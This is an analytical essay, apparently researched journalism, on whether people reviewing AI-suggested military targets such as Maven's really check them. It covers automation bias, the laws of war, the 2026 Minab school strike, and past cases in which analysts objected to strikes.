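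The targeter's change of heart also suggests a problem that better software could make worse. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a wary reviewer catches 80 of the mistakes, so 20 wrong targets go forward. A new version makes only 50 mistakes, but the reviewer now trusts it and catches half, so 25 go forward. In this example, the new version lets fewer wrong targets through only if the reviewer catches more than 60 per cent of its mistakes.

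### People without software also get it wrong

Supporters of these systems reply that critics compare them with an unrealistically good analyst. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and trusted their own mistaken judgment. Crews have also relied on automated systems that were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries killed three people, partly because their automated systems misidentified aircraft and the crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings.

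Unaided analysts also missed a great deal. Manson told PBS that before Maven the Pentagon looked at perhaps 4 per cent of its drone footage. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she describes five people staring at a screen all day and still "missing a lot". Their attention may have faded, as viewers' attention did in the second hour of the old prison-film experiments that RAND reviewed. After developers improved the algorithms in Somalia, one algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen, which could have saved the lives of soldiers nearby.

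The West Point results also support this reply. Cadets got 23 per cent of the practice rounds wrong, with no AI, no time limit and nothing hidden. If they did as well in the real rounds, then out of 100 rounds with wrong AI advice they would have been wrong on their own in 23, and the AI would have misled them in about eight more. The human check would have failed in about 31 rounds, about a quarter of them because of automation bias and the rest because people misread the picture.

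People also defer to other people. The cadets changed their answers about as often after a human analyst's advice as after the AI's. A junior analyst who hears a colonel call something a launcher is in a similar position, and the colonel can also affect the analyst's career. In Gaza, according to the officer called B., pressure from superiors for more targets led officers to lower the Lavender score required for a target. A reviewer without software might have given way to the same pressure.

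The software could also improve review by taking over the easy cases. If an analyst used to spend six hours of an eight-hour shift collecting files and now spends one, she has seven hours for judgment instead of two. With ten doubtful targets a day, she could give each 42 minutes instead of 12. Manson reports that the system's supporters say the machine "can't be worse than a human", and adds that nobody knows yet.

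I think the reply refutes the claim that adding software must make targeting worse. It does less to show that a person who approves the software's suggestions is checking them. The 42 minutes are available for checking only if the commander doesn't fill them with more targets, and an analyst who would have missed the person in the bushes may also miss the software's mistakes. To settle the matter, a military would have to give analysts the same images with and without the software, include some wrong suggestions, and publish how many errors got through in each case.

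### What the law asks of the reviewer

The main legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires feasible precautions.

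Article 57 sets no minimum time for a check and doesn't mention software. Governments generally read "feasible" as practicable given the military and other circumstances at the time. A commander may therefore use a software label as part of verifying a target. But relying on the label alone would be hard to defend if a better check was practicable, such as opening last month's photograph of the warehouse.

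Software can therefore raise the legal standard. A commander facing a moving launcher could reasonably say there was no time to check the old file when finding it took an hour and two terminals, but that excuse mostly disappears when the file is one click away. The article's text doesn't settle whether a commander can plead a shortage of analysts that the armed force itself created. If six people were too few to check 300 targets, one could argue that the force should have kept 30 or attacked fewer targets.

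Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on the subject, has less bearing on this question than its reputation suggests. The version issued in January 2023 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its strictest requirements, including review by senior officials, apply to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven recommends targets and a person then selects them, so in that role it isn't an autonomous weapon, even if the person reviews each recommendation only briefly.

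The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those whose software points out possible targets to an operator, but it generally exempts them from the senior review as long as the operator chooses what to engage. It also concerns weapon systems, and a platform that shows maps and files to a whole headquarters is hard to describe as one. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. The worry about autonomous weapons is that nobody decides, but decision-support software leaves the decision to a person, who may not know enough to make it.

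The boundary between targeting software and semi-autonomous weapons is getting less clear. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publication Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. It reports that parts of the platform behind Maven can run automatically until a person approves the target, after which the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Software that does this for a launcher starts to resemble part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Kahn and colleagues, also writing that month, still cite the 2023 directive as American policy.

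Some newer international texts address automation bias directly. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding. In May 2025 a UN expert group included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias in a provisional text, but the group's subject is again autonomous weapons.

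### Five conditions, applied to one screen

A review is real if the reviewer would probably answer differently for a wrong target than for a right one. To reach her own view, she needs time, access to the underlying evidence and some independence from the machine's suggestion. For that view to affect the strike, she needs the authority to say no and must not be penalized for saying it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give a simple example of a review that works. Software flags an unarmed person as a threat, an operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. They also warn that a person in the loop may lack the understanding, speed or mental capacity to step in.

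Suppose an analyst is looking at a Maven-style screen that shows a warehouse, with yellow boxes around three lorries and a line of text suggesting that the building is a rocket store. Beside it are tonight's video, a satellite photograph from last month and a three-year-old file. She can accept the suggestion or reject it.

#### Time

At the Army's hoped-for pace of 1,000 decisions an hour, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for the warehouse. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, it would have 84 minutes. So the software doesn't determine whether the reviewer has time, and the commander could set a minimum review time for buildings that civilians might use. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a pilot choosing from an AI-supplied list in the rush of combat could overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly listed as a threat.

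But having more time isn't enough to ensure that a person judges the target. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment outside the military, people took longer over decisions when more depended on them, yet tended to defer more often to wrong AI advice. The increase in deference was a trend rather than a firm result, but it makes sense, because someone who spends ten minutes looking for reasons why the suggestion might be right will usually find some.

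#### Access to the underlying evidence

The person approving a target can easily check the evidence, since she can open the video, the photograph and the file on her screen. How the screen displays a detection also matters. Maven's developers had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering him with a coloured blob that could hide a weapon on his shoulder.

The line of text is a bigger problem if a language model wrote it, because it may leave out doubts that appear in the reports behind it. Those reports may not be the original evidence either. Manson told PBS that some US agencies produce intelligence documents entirely with AI and that no human ever reads them. The reviewer can easily check the file's date, but she may not think to if she expects the software to flag stale information. She also cannot see why the model boxed the lorries, but she can look at them herself,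 so this matters far less than it would if the screen showed only a score.

#### Independence from the suggestion

The screen meets this condition worst, because the person approving the target sees the boxes and the words "rocket store" before she has formed an opinion. The cadets, who answered before seeing advice, resisted wrong advice fairly well, while the radiologists, who saw a suggestion first, often didn't. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the order may explain only part of the gap. Still, a unit could easily copy the cadets' order. For one target in ten, say, the screen could show the plain video, ask her what she sees, and then show the boxes.

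A second reviewer helps only if he also judges independently. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of wrong targets, and they work separately on errors that are equally hard for both, they would both miss 9 per cent. If the second reviewer simply follows the first's approval, they still miss 30 per cent, although the record shows two signatures.

Long use of the software may weaken analysts' independent judgment even when the boxes are hidden. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who learned the job on Maven could look at unmarked video and still pick out the same things Maven would have marked. Some analysts would therefore need regular practice without it, which would take up time the software was meant to save.

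#### Authority to say no

The analyst's reject button may have only a small effect. It may remove the label from the lorries, or the proposal from her queue, while a colleague nominates the same building from another feed. Under American doctrine, the commander could also go ahead despite her doubts. She would be a check, in the sense used here, only if her rejection put the target on hold until someone with the power to decide had read her reason.

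AI may also reduce the number of points at which a person can refuse. Manson told PBS that in an unclassified demonstration, the 18th Airborne Corps had people at six points in its decision cycle and used AI to remove them from three. At one of the remaining three, people only supervised and could step in if needed, so the process waited for a person to decide at only two. Some of the removed points may have been form-filling, but a headquarters would need to know which ones before removing them. In trials that Rozouvan describes, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. That soldier may have the authority to refuse but is unlikely to have the warehouse's file.

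#### No penalty for saying it

The screen doesn't show whether this condition holds. If the unit reports how many targets each analyst signs off, the one who opens the three-year-old file looks slow, and a supervisor who has heard that a colleague can handle 80 an hour may ask what is wrong with her. The soldier from the Israeli targets division described that kind of pressure, feeling that superiors judged the unit by its output. The software could add to it if accepting a target took one click but rejecting one required a written explanation. Public descriptions of Maven don't cover this detail.

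Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, so an analyst who wrongly held up a strike might fare better than one who wrongly approved it. But in a headquarters, a launcher that escaped may fire on friendly troops that evening, and everyone will know who rejected the target, while a strike on the wrong warehouse may never be investigated. A commander could change that balance by protecting analysts whose honest doubts turn out to be mistaken and by investigating approvals as carefully as refusals.

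## What did people and software each miss before the Minab school strike?

When American staff prepared to attack Iran in February 2026, they relied on a record more than ten years old. It listed a building in the southern town of Minab as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The building had since become a primary school. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles destroyed it and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children by one count.

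The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Most of the evidence about who did what comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and their accounts don't always agree.

### How the record became wrong

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree"), stood on land that had belonged to the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show one compound in 2013 and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls turned blue and pink. By 2018 the yard had a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

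Some pupils were the children of Guard officers at the base, and others were local children, many of them from the Baluch minority.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded that the site had changed. But the note went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use for targeting. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs that database, and The Decoder reports delays in moving to its replacement.

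It isn't clear whether the analyst explicitly called the building a school. Bloomberg's sources described remarks about modifications to the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note about new walls would be easier to overlook than one containing the word "school". Either way, target developers didn't know. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who has pressed the Pentagon on the strike, wrote that the site continued to pass revalidation as a military target.

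### The days before the attack

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished in September, draws on interviews with officials who took part in the Pentagon's review. The officials described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The New Indian Express, which retells the investigation, says that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The Guard's navy was high on the list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

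In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including judging how each one served the operation's aims. People involved in the review said Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Some staff at US Central Command also expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but the officials could not explain why.

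People still reviewed the site after Maven had processed it, but confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express. Focus.ua's Ukrainian summary, *Провал розвідки і технологій*, quotes a Pentagon official from the review as saying that they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab showed one should never be too confident.

Cohen reports in the CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency". According to Common Dreams' summary of an earlier CNN report, commanders had received messages that the intelligence needed re-vetting. Analysts could not update all of it before the attack.

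The two accounts are hard to combine. If databases already contained warnings about old intelligence, staff did not need Maven to discover the problem. Perhaps the warnings reached senior commanders but not the people reviewing individual sites, or covered so many targets that nobody treated them as a reason to doubt this one. It would help to know whether Maven displayed the warnings next to the Minab site. If it did, people ignored them. If it didn't, a system meant to bring everything onto one screen had left out one of the most useful facts about the target.

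### The morning of 28 February

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the morning at the school, using satellite images, videos and interviews with people in and outside Iran. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, the teachers decided to send the children home and called parents to collect them. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

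One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven. They said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials in the Pentagon's review said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself, but found that the attack struck at least five buildings in the compound.

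Airwars spent months identifying the dead and has named 157 of them, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents, each of whom lost at least one child. Airwars (2026) also lists at least 95 wounded and gives an upper estimate of 168 deaths, which matches the total that Iranian state media reported within days. Other Iranian figures reach 175 or more. The list of names is better evidence than any official total because the government used the deaths heavily in its propaganda and shut down the internet on the day of the attack.

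### An investigation without a report

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the US was responsible, but President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

The military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. Cohen's sources said that staff completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and that these indicated the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

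A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. One of the sources said both could have run at once. The source thought leaders feared a repeat of the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment angered the White House and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and the agency's director later lost his job. Whether or not the assessment was the reason, his dismissal gave other analysts cause to worry about reporting unwelcome findings.

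The general submitted an initial report in April, and Central Command has held it since. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and published details in less than a month.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime, though Hindustan Times notes that the finding isn't binding. The mission said the US had not taken every feasible step to check whether the building was a military target, and that this was worse than negligence. A senior administration official had told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, which doesn't address whether it checked the target properly. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued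 in March that the duty to take all feasible precautions applies even if nobody meant to hit a school.

24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu* reports that more than 70 Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth on 8 October to explain civilian casualties in Iran. A week later, Bloomberg reported that his advisers intended to hold the report on the school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though nobody had made a final decision. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* includes this account and describes a House defence bill that would give the Pentagon 30 days to hand over the report once it is complete. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days might not start for a long time.

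### The cuts to civilian harm teams

Civilian harm teams map the people and protected buildings near possible targets and suggest ways to lower the risk to them, such as using a smaller bomb. They also help check that targets are military and compile no-strike lists, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon built up the teams after the Kabul strike, then dismantled most of them under Hegseth.

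| Group | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's main office for this work | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 |
| Several teams across the Pentagon combined | Nearly 200, judging by a cut of roughly 90 per cent | Fewer than 20 |

The figures for the center come from an internal Pentagon report that sources shared with The Intercept for *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Two defence officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

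The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined the wider programme, which had set 133 actions under 11 objectives in 2022. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly met seven of the objectives and partly met four. By the deadline at the end of September 2025, it had fully met none of them. Some of the problems began before Hegseth took office. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024.

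In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Army secretary proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department acted as though he had. Its components stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to start operating that October, stopped holding the committee's meetings, and lost or reassigned many staff. One official said that a regional command had largely given up its people and duties by March 2025.

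The Inspector General warned that the Pentagon may be breaking a policy that federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy partly agreed but said a plan to ensure compliance was unnecessary, so the recommendation remains unresolved. Just Security reports doubts about the independence of the Inspector General's office, because its new head has past ties to the Trump administration. If those ties affected the report, they probably made it milder.

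While the center was losing staff, it developed an AI assistant that cut the time to produce a civilian assessment by 97 per cent in one Army exercise. At that speed, nine people might do more than 40 did before. But the figure measures only speed, and an assistant working from records that omit a school would probably omit it too.

### Were people, procedures or software to blame?

Albergotti's sources blamed people. According to Newser's summary, they said analysts missed subtle but important changes in the satellite images, and staff either overlooked the school or never entered it in American databases. The earliest findings of the Pentagon's investigation also suggested human error. Officers at Central Command built the target coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to The New York Times (2026), and officials did not yet know why nobody had double-checked it. heise online's *Alleged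 US attack on school in Iran* adds that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target, contrary to widespread early reports.

This is good evidence that a machine did not pick out a school by itself. But the 2019 note weakens the claim that analysts missed the changes, since at least one analyst saw and recorded them. The US official who spoke to the Associated Press said instead that the analyst's discovery was not shared between agencies and that the review process may have systematic faults. If so, a more careful reviewer would have helped only by looking beyond the database, and records of other sites could contain the same kind of mistake.

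Officials in the Pentagon's review also blamed overreliance on AI, mainly meaning that staff trusted Maven to find problems in the data. Albergotti's article argues that humans were at fault, but it also warns that people may rely too much on machine outputs. The two explanations are compatible, because trusting software to do a check it does not do is a human error.

Palantir said that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

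That is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but it does less to show that the company did what it should have. Company staff, including former senior officers, work on the software inside military headquarters, some of them at Central Command, so they may have been able to notice what users wrongly expected of it. It is not known whether they did.

The false database record explains more of the error than the software does. If someone had corrected it in 2019, the school would almost certainly not have been on the target list, with or without Maven. If Maven had not existed, planners could still have used the false record. The 2003 Iraq campaign struck hundreds of aim points a day without such software. A slower process might have left the Minab site for later, but the site might also have kept its place because the Guard's navy was a priority. The rush and the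 misplaced trust help explain why nobody corrected the record before the strike.

### Palantir's new checks

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for factors that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. It is impossible to judge how well they work without knowing how many targets they examined, how many errors they missed and how many false alarms they raised.

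The company built them within seven months, which suggests that some automated check was technically possible before the war. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon asked for one.

Whether the new tools would have saved the school depends on the data they can reach. A program that checked the targeting database only for internal contradictions would have found none in the false record. One with access to the 2019 note, recent images or public maps would have had a good chance of catching the error. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and people to review anything odd. In this case, the comparison would have shown a primary school where the database listed a military building.

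But if reviewers began to check unflagged targets less closely, sites with no website or public map entry could be worse off.

### Would the missing people have caught the error?

The analysts who could have re-vetted the site probably had the best chance of catching the error. Checking a recent satellite image of each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would have taken 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Ten minutes is too short to establish what every building is for, but it is enough to notice something odd and set the target aside. At Minab, a wall, separate public entrances and play markings together should have raised doubts, though a football pitch alone would not have settled the matter, since soldiers also play football.

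But earlier reviewers had passed the site while many of the same signs were visible. They may have used old images, or looked at new ones expecting to see a base. Vetting the site again could have failed in the same way if reviewers started by asking whether it was still a Guard facility, but would probably have succeeded if they started by asking what the building was.

Central Command's full civilian harm team would have started by asking who lived, worked or studied near the target. Ten people working eight hours a day for five days would have had 24 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while the one person left would have had less than two and a half. In 24 minutes, someone looking for civilians could easily have opened a public map. Even so, according to the Los Angeles Times article, it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site.

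But even a fully staffed team might not have seen the target. Reviews by these teams were routine in recent years but not mandatory, and officials in the Pentagon's review said the team was left out partly by choice, separate from the staff shortage. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. If that is right, restoring the nine lost posts at Central Command would not have helped unless commanders also had to consult the people in them.

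Wes Bryant, who ran civilian harm assessments at the center until the department forced him out, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said that staff already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there. Bryant has a grievance against the department, but this second claim criticizes his own programme. The school had already been open for years when he worked there. Target developers did not know it was a school, so presumably it wasn't on the list even while the center had its full staff. With more time, staff might have added it, but only if someone had got to the one in Minab among all the schools in Iran.

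The staff whose work on target lists Maven shortened would probably not have caught the error. Their task was to judge how striking a site would serve the operation's aims, and anyone who believed the record would have concluded that striking a Guard naval facility would serve them well. They might have come across an image of the site, but their task did not require them to look for a school. Adding lawyers or senior officers would probably not have helped either if they had all read the same label.

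A Tomahawk missile has no crew who could call off the attack. The sky over Minab was clear that morning and hundreds of children were at the school, so a drone crew filming the yard would very likely have seen them. But on the first day of a war, Iran's air defences might have shot down a drone over the base, and the military could not have watched a thousand targets at once, so live observation was a realistic safeguard for only some of them.

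A timely correction might not have kept the children safe, because the rest of the compound would still have been a target. Planners would have had to work out what bombs on the neighbouring buildings could do to the school. They could have spared those buildings, used smaller weapons or attacked at night, when the classrooms were empty, but only if they knew the school was there.

The analyst knew in 2019 that something had changed, and recorded it almost seven years before the strike. In a letter of 24 July, Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth seven questions about the case and requested answers by 14 August. The first two were what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a potential target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target after someone raises a concern. If there were no such procedures, the analyst could do little beyond writing the note. If there were, either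 the analyst did not use them or somebody received the warning and left the target on the list.

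## Have analysts ever stopped violence by objecting?

An analyst's 2019 note did not save the school in Minab, but other analysts have refused to do work that a strike depended on, argued with the people preparing one, or exposed a strike after it killed civilians. Refusals that stopped an attack are the rarest of these. The public record contains one fairly well-attested case involving an intelligence analyst, from more than 20 years ago.

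### The lieutenant in Unit 8200

In January 2003 two suicide bombers killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, and the Israeli government told the army to list targets for retaliation. The high command chose an office in the West Bank city of Nablus that belonged to Fatah, the party of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. McGreal (2003) reports in *Israeli officer tried for sabotaging raid* that the army accused an officer of Unit 8200, whom the press called Lieutenant A, of withholding information the air force needed to plan the attack. Israel National News reported that he handed it over too late to be used, and that the attack did not happen.

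The lieutenant told his questioners that he wanted to "prevent injury to innocent Palestinians" and considered the order "clearly illegal". In Israel, soldiers must disobey a plainly unlawful order. According to SpyTalk, a judge used the image of a "black flag" to describe such orders at the trial of soldiers who massacred 49 Arab villagers in 1956. The lieutenant's tribunal rejected his argument. He kept his rank but lost his post, and reports differ on whether the army gave him an administrative job or a place in a less prestigious unit.

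Many of the details come from one Israeli newspaper, Maariv. But *Israeli soldier foils attack on Palestinians*, in The Irish Times, reports that the army confirmed to reporters that it had removed an intelligence officer who disobeyed a direct order and impaired an operation. It is unclear how many people would have been in the office, or whether the air force attacked it later.

The lieutenant stopped the attack by withholding something the planners needed and could not get elsewhere in time, not by persuading anyone that the attack was wrong. Once the army had replaced him, he could not have stopped the next one. An officer with worse judgment could have used the same method to protect a bomb workshop. The army refuses to permit conscientious objection, arguing that it would harm Israel's security.

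### The screeners over Uruzgan

Most analysts who object do so by warning someone, and the best-documented warnings come from Afghanistan. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were at the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, when three vehicles appeared in the hills. A Predator drone crew in Nevada tracked the vehicles, and video analysts in Florida, whom the Air Force calls screeners, watched the same video.

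The screeners could not speak to the commander on the ground. They typed messages to the drone crew's mission coordinator, and the pilot decided what to radio to the air controller with the troops. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the exchange from the military's investigation.

| Time | What the screeners reported | What the drone crew did |
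|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A man in the pick-up may have a weapon | Passed it on at once as a possible rifle |
| 5:36 | At least one child near another vehicle | Disputed it among themselves |
| 5:38 | Two children | Passed it on as "two possible children" |
| 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving the area | Replied that they might be flanking the troops (circling round to attack) |
| Soon after | The vehicles are too far from the troops to be flanking them | Did not pass it on |
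| After 7:30 | 21 men, no women, two possible children | Passed it on, then added their own guess that the children were in their early teens |

The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report rifles. When the air controller heard the crew's estimate of the children's ages, he answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

Aircraft attacked the vehicles later that morning, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, all civilians. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the ground commander had believed the convoy was trying to outflank him. The screeners had contradicted the reason he gave for the strike, but their message never reached him. The command found that the drone personnel had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking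 force.

The screeners made mistakes too. They reported possible weapons and counted no women, although women were travelling in the vehicles. They later changed their report of two children to one adolescent. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the army captain based his order to strike partly on analysis by the woman overseeing them, a civilian employee of the contractor SAIC. He also had intercepts of conversations about insurgents massing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), and the Afghan troops beside him thought the vehicles were bringing reinforcements. If he had received all the messages, he might still have attacked, but he would have had to explain why vehicles about 11 kilometres away were a threat.

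More analysts would not have helped. The Florida base had already doubled every position that night because there were so many people and vehicles to follow. The extra screeners still depended on the same coordinator and pilot. Their supervisor later said that what the crew told the troops was "the biggest wild card", because his team could not hear it.

Other people could have slowed the strike. The special forces' operations centre in Kandahar could read the screeners' chat, but the officer on the night shift had been in the job for three weeks and saw no need to wake anyone. His replacement noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and fetched a military lawyer, who arrived shortly after eight. Nobody had consulted a lawyer during the night. At 8:20 a colonel at a higher headquarters, whose deputy had just told him it was better to wait, rang Kandahar. The commander there understood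 that the colonel wanted the vehicles struck.

General Stanley McChrystal, who led the coalition forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two lower-ranking ones. He also ordered changes to training, including standard terms for stressful situations. The Army later warned in its guidance that the word "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent without good reason. The screeners' warning therefore had some effect, but only on future operations.

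### An analyst's doubts in 2011

A year later, another unit made such warnings less likely to get through. In April 2011, Taliban fighters ambushed a group of Marines in Helmand, and a Predator crew saw three figures firing in a poppy field. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that an analyst watching the video at an Air National Guard base in Indiana typed that the three were friendly, then that they were not, then that he could not tell. He remained certain that they were shooting away from the Marines on the road.

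The trainee who received the analyst's messages thought he was wrong about the direction of the shots, asked him to check, and did not tell the drone crew. The analyst could not hear the radio traffic showing that a strike was imminent. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic. The pilot later watched the recording and saw that the analyst had been right about the shots.

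The battalion that approved the strike had recently revised its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts. The analysts said they were trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or evidence of a possible war crime. The investigating officer nevertheless wrote that they should have pressed their concerns harder. He put much of the blame on the platoon's lieutenant, who did not know where some of his men were, but found nobody culpably negligent.

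The battalion made the rule because Marines under attack were supposed to get air or artillery support within ten minutes, and an analyst who spent five of them debating the picture might get people killed. But the rule applied to good and bad comments alike, and it gave the people best able to study the picture the least chance to speak.

### Talon Anvil

Between 2014 and 2019 the United States dropped about 112,000 bombs and missiles on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. A cell called Talon Anvil chose most of the targets. In Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Dave Philipps of The New York Times said the cell had about 20 people, mainly soldiers from the Army's elite Delta Force, who worked in three shifts and launched something like 80 or 90 per cent of the strikes. He had no exact count because the unit was secret.

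An ordinary strike needed a period of observation and then approval from a commander, who might have a lawyer beside him. The rules let a unit skip those steps in self-defence, when its own people or allies are about to die. According to Philipps's sources, the commander said "no" or "wait" too often for the cell's liking, so it classed the vast majority of its strikes as self-defence. It used the exception even for targets far from the front.

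Air Force intelligence analysts argued with the cell over a secure telephone, senior CIA officials complained to special operations leaders, and some pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), which summarised the Times's reporting. A pilot who refuses is in a similar position to the lieutenant, because that bomb cannot fall without him. But another aircraft may be nearby to strike instead, and nobody has said how many refusals there were or how many saved the people below. The analysts could only argue, because the cell made the final decision.

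In March 2017 the cell told a drone team that it wanted to use up all the drone's weapons, and pointed to a building it believed was a command centre in the farming village of Karama. The team saw no movement, picked up no enemy phones or radios, and was inclined to watch for a couple of hours. The cell ordered it to drop a 500-pound bomb at once. Women and children came out of the building, and the team counted more than two dozen people dead or badly hurt. It reported the casualties immediately, but Central Command later told the Times that the strike had never happened.

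Some of the people Philipps interviewed defended the cell, arguing that a more cautious campaign might have taken eight years instead of four and left more civilians living under Islamic State for longer. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who studied the figures, found that the rate of civilian casualties rose every year the cell operated in Syria, and reached ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. He could not explain so large a difference by the ordinary hazards of war.

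Talon Anvil had about as many members as the Maven cell in the Army's exercises. By Manson's dating, the Karama strike came nine months before the military first used Maven's models in Syria. So a small group could run most of an air war, and override the people who disagreed with it, before AI targeting was widespread. But dozens of other people watched the group's work from Nevada, California and Qatar, and some of them eventually talked.

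### Exposing a strike afterwards

On 18 March 2019, bombs hit a crowd near the Syrian town of Baghuz, where Islamic State was making its last stand. Central Command says an allied Syrian force was in danger of being overrun and had reported no civilians in the area. The only American drone the strike cell knew of had a standard-definition camera, which showed no civilians either. The cell did not know that a second drone, with a better camera, was also overhead.

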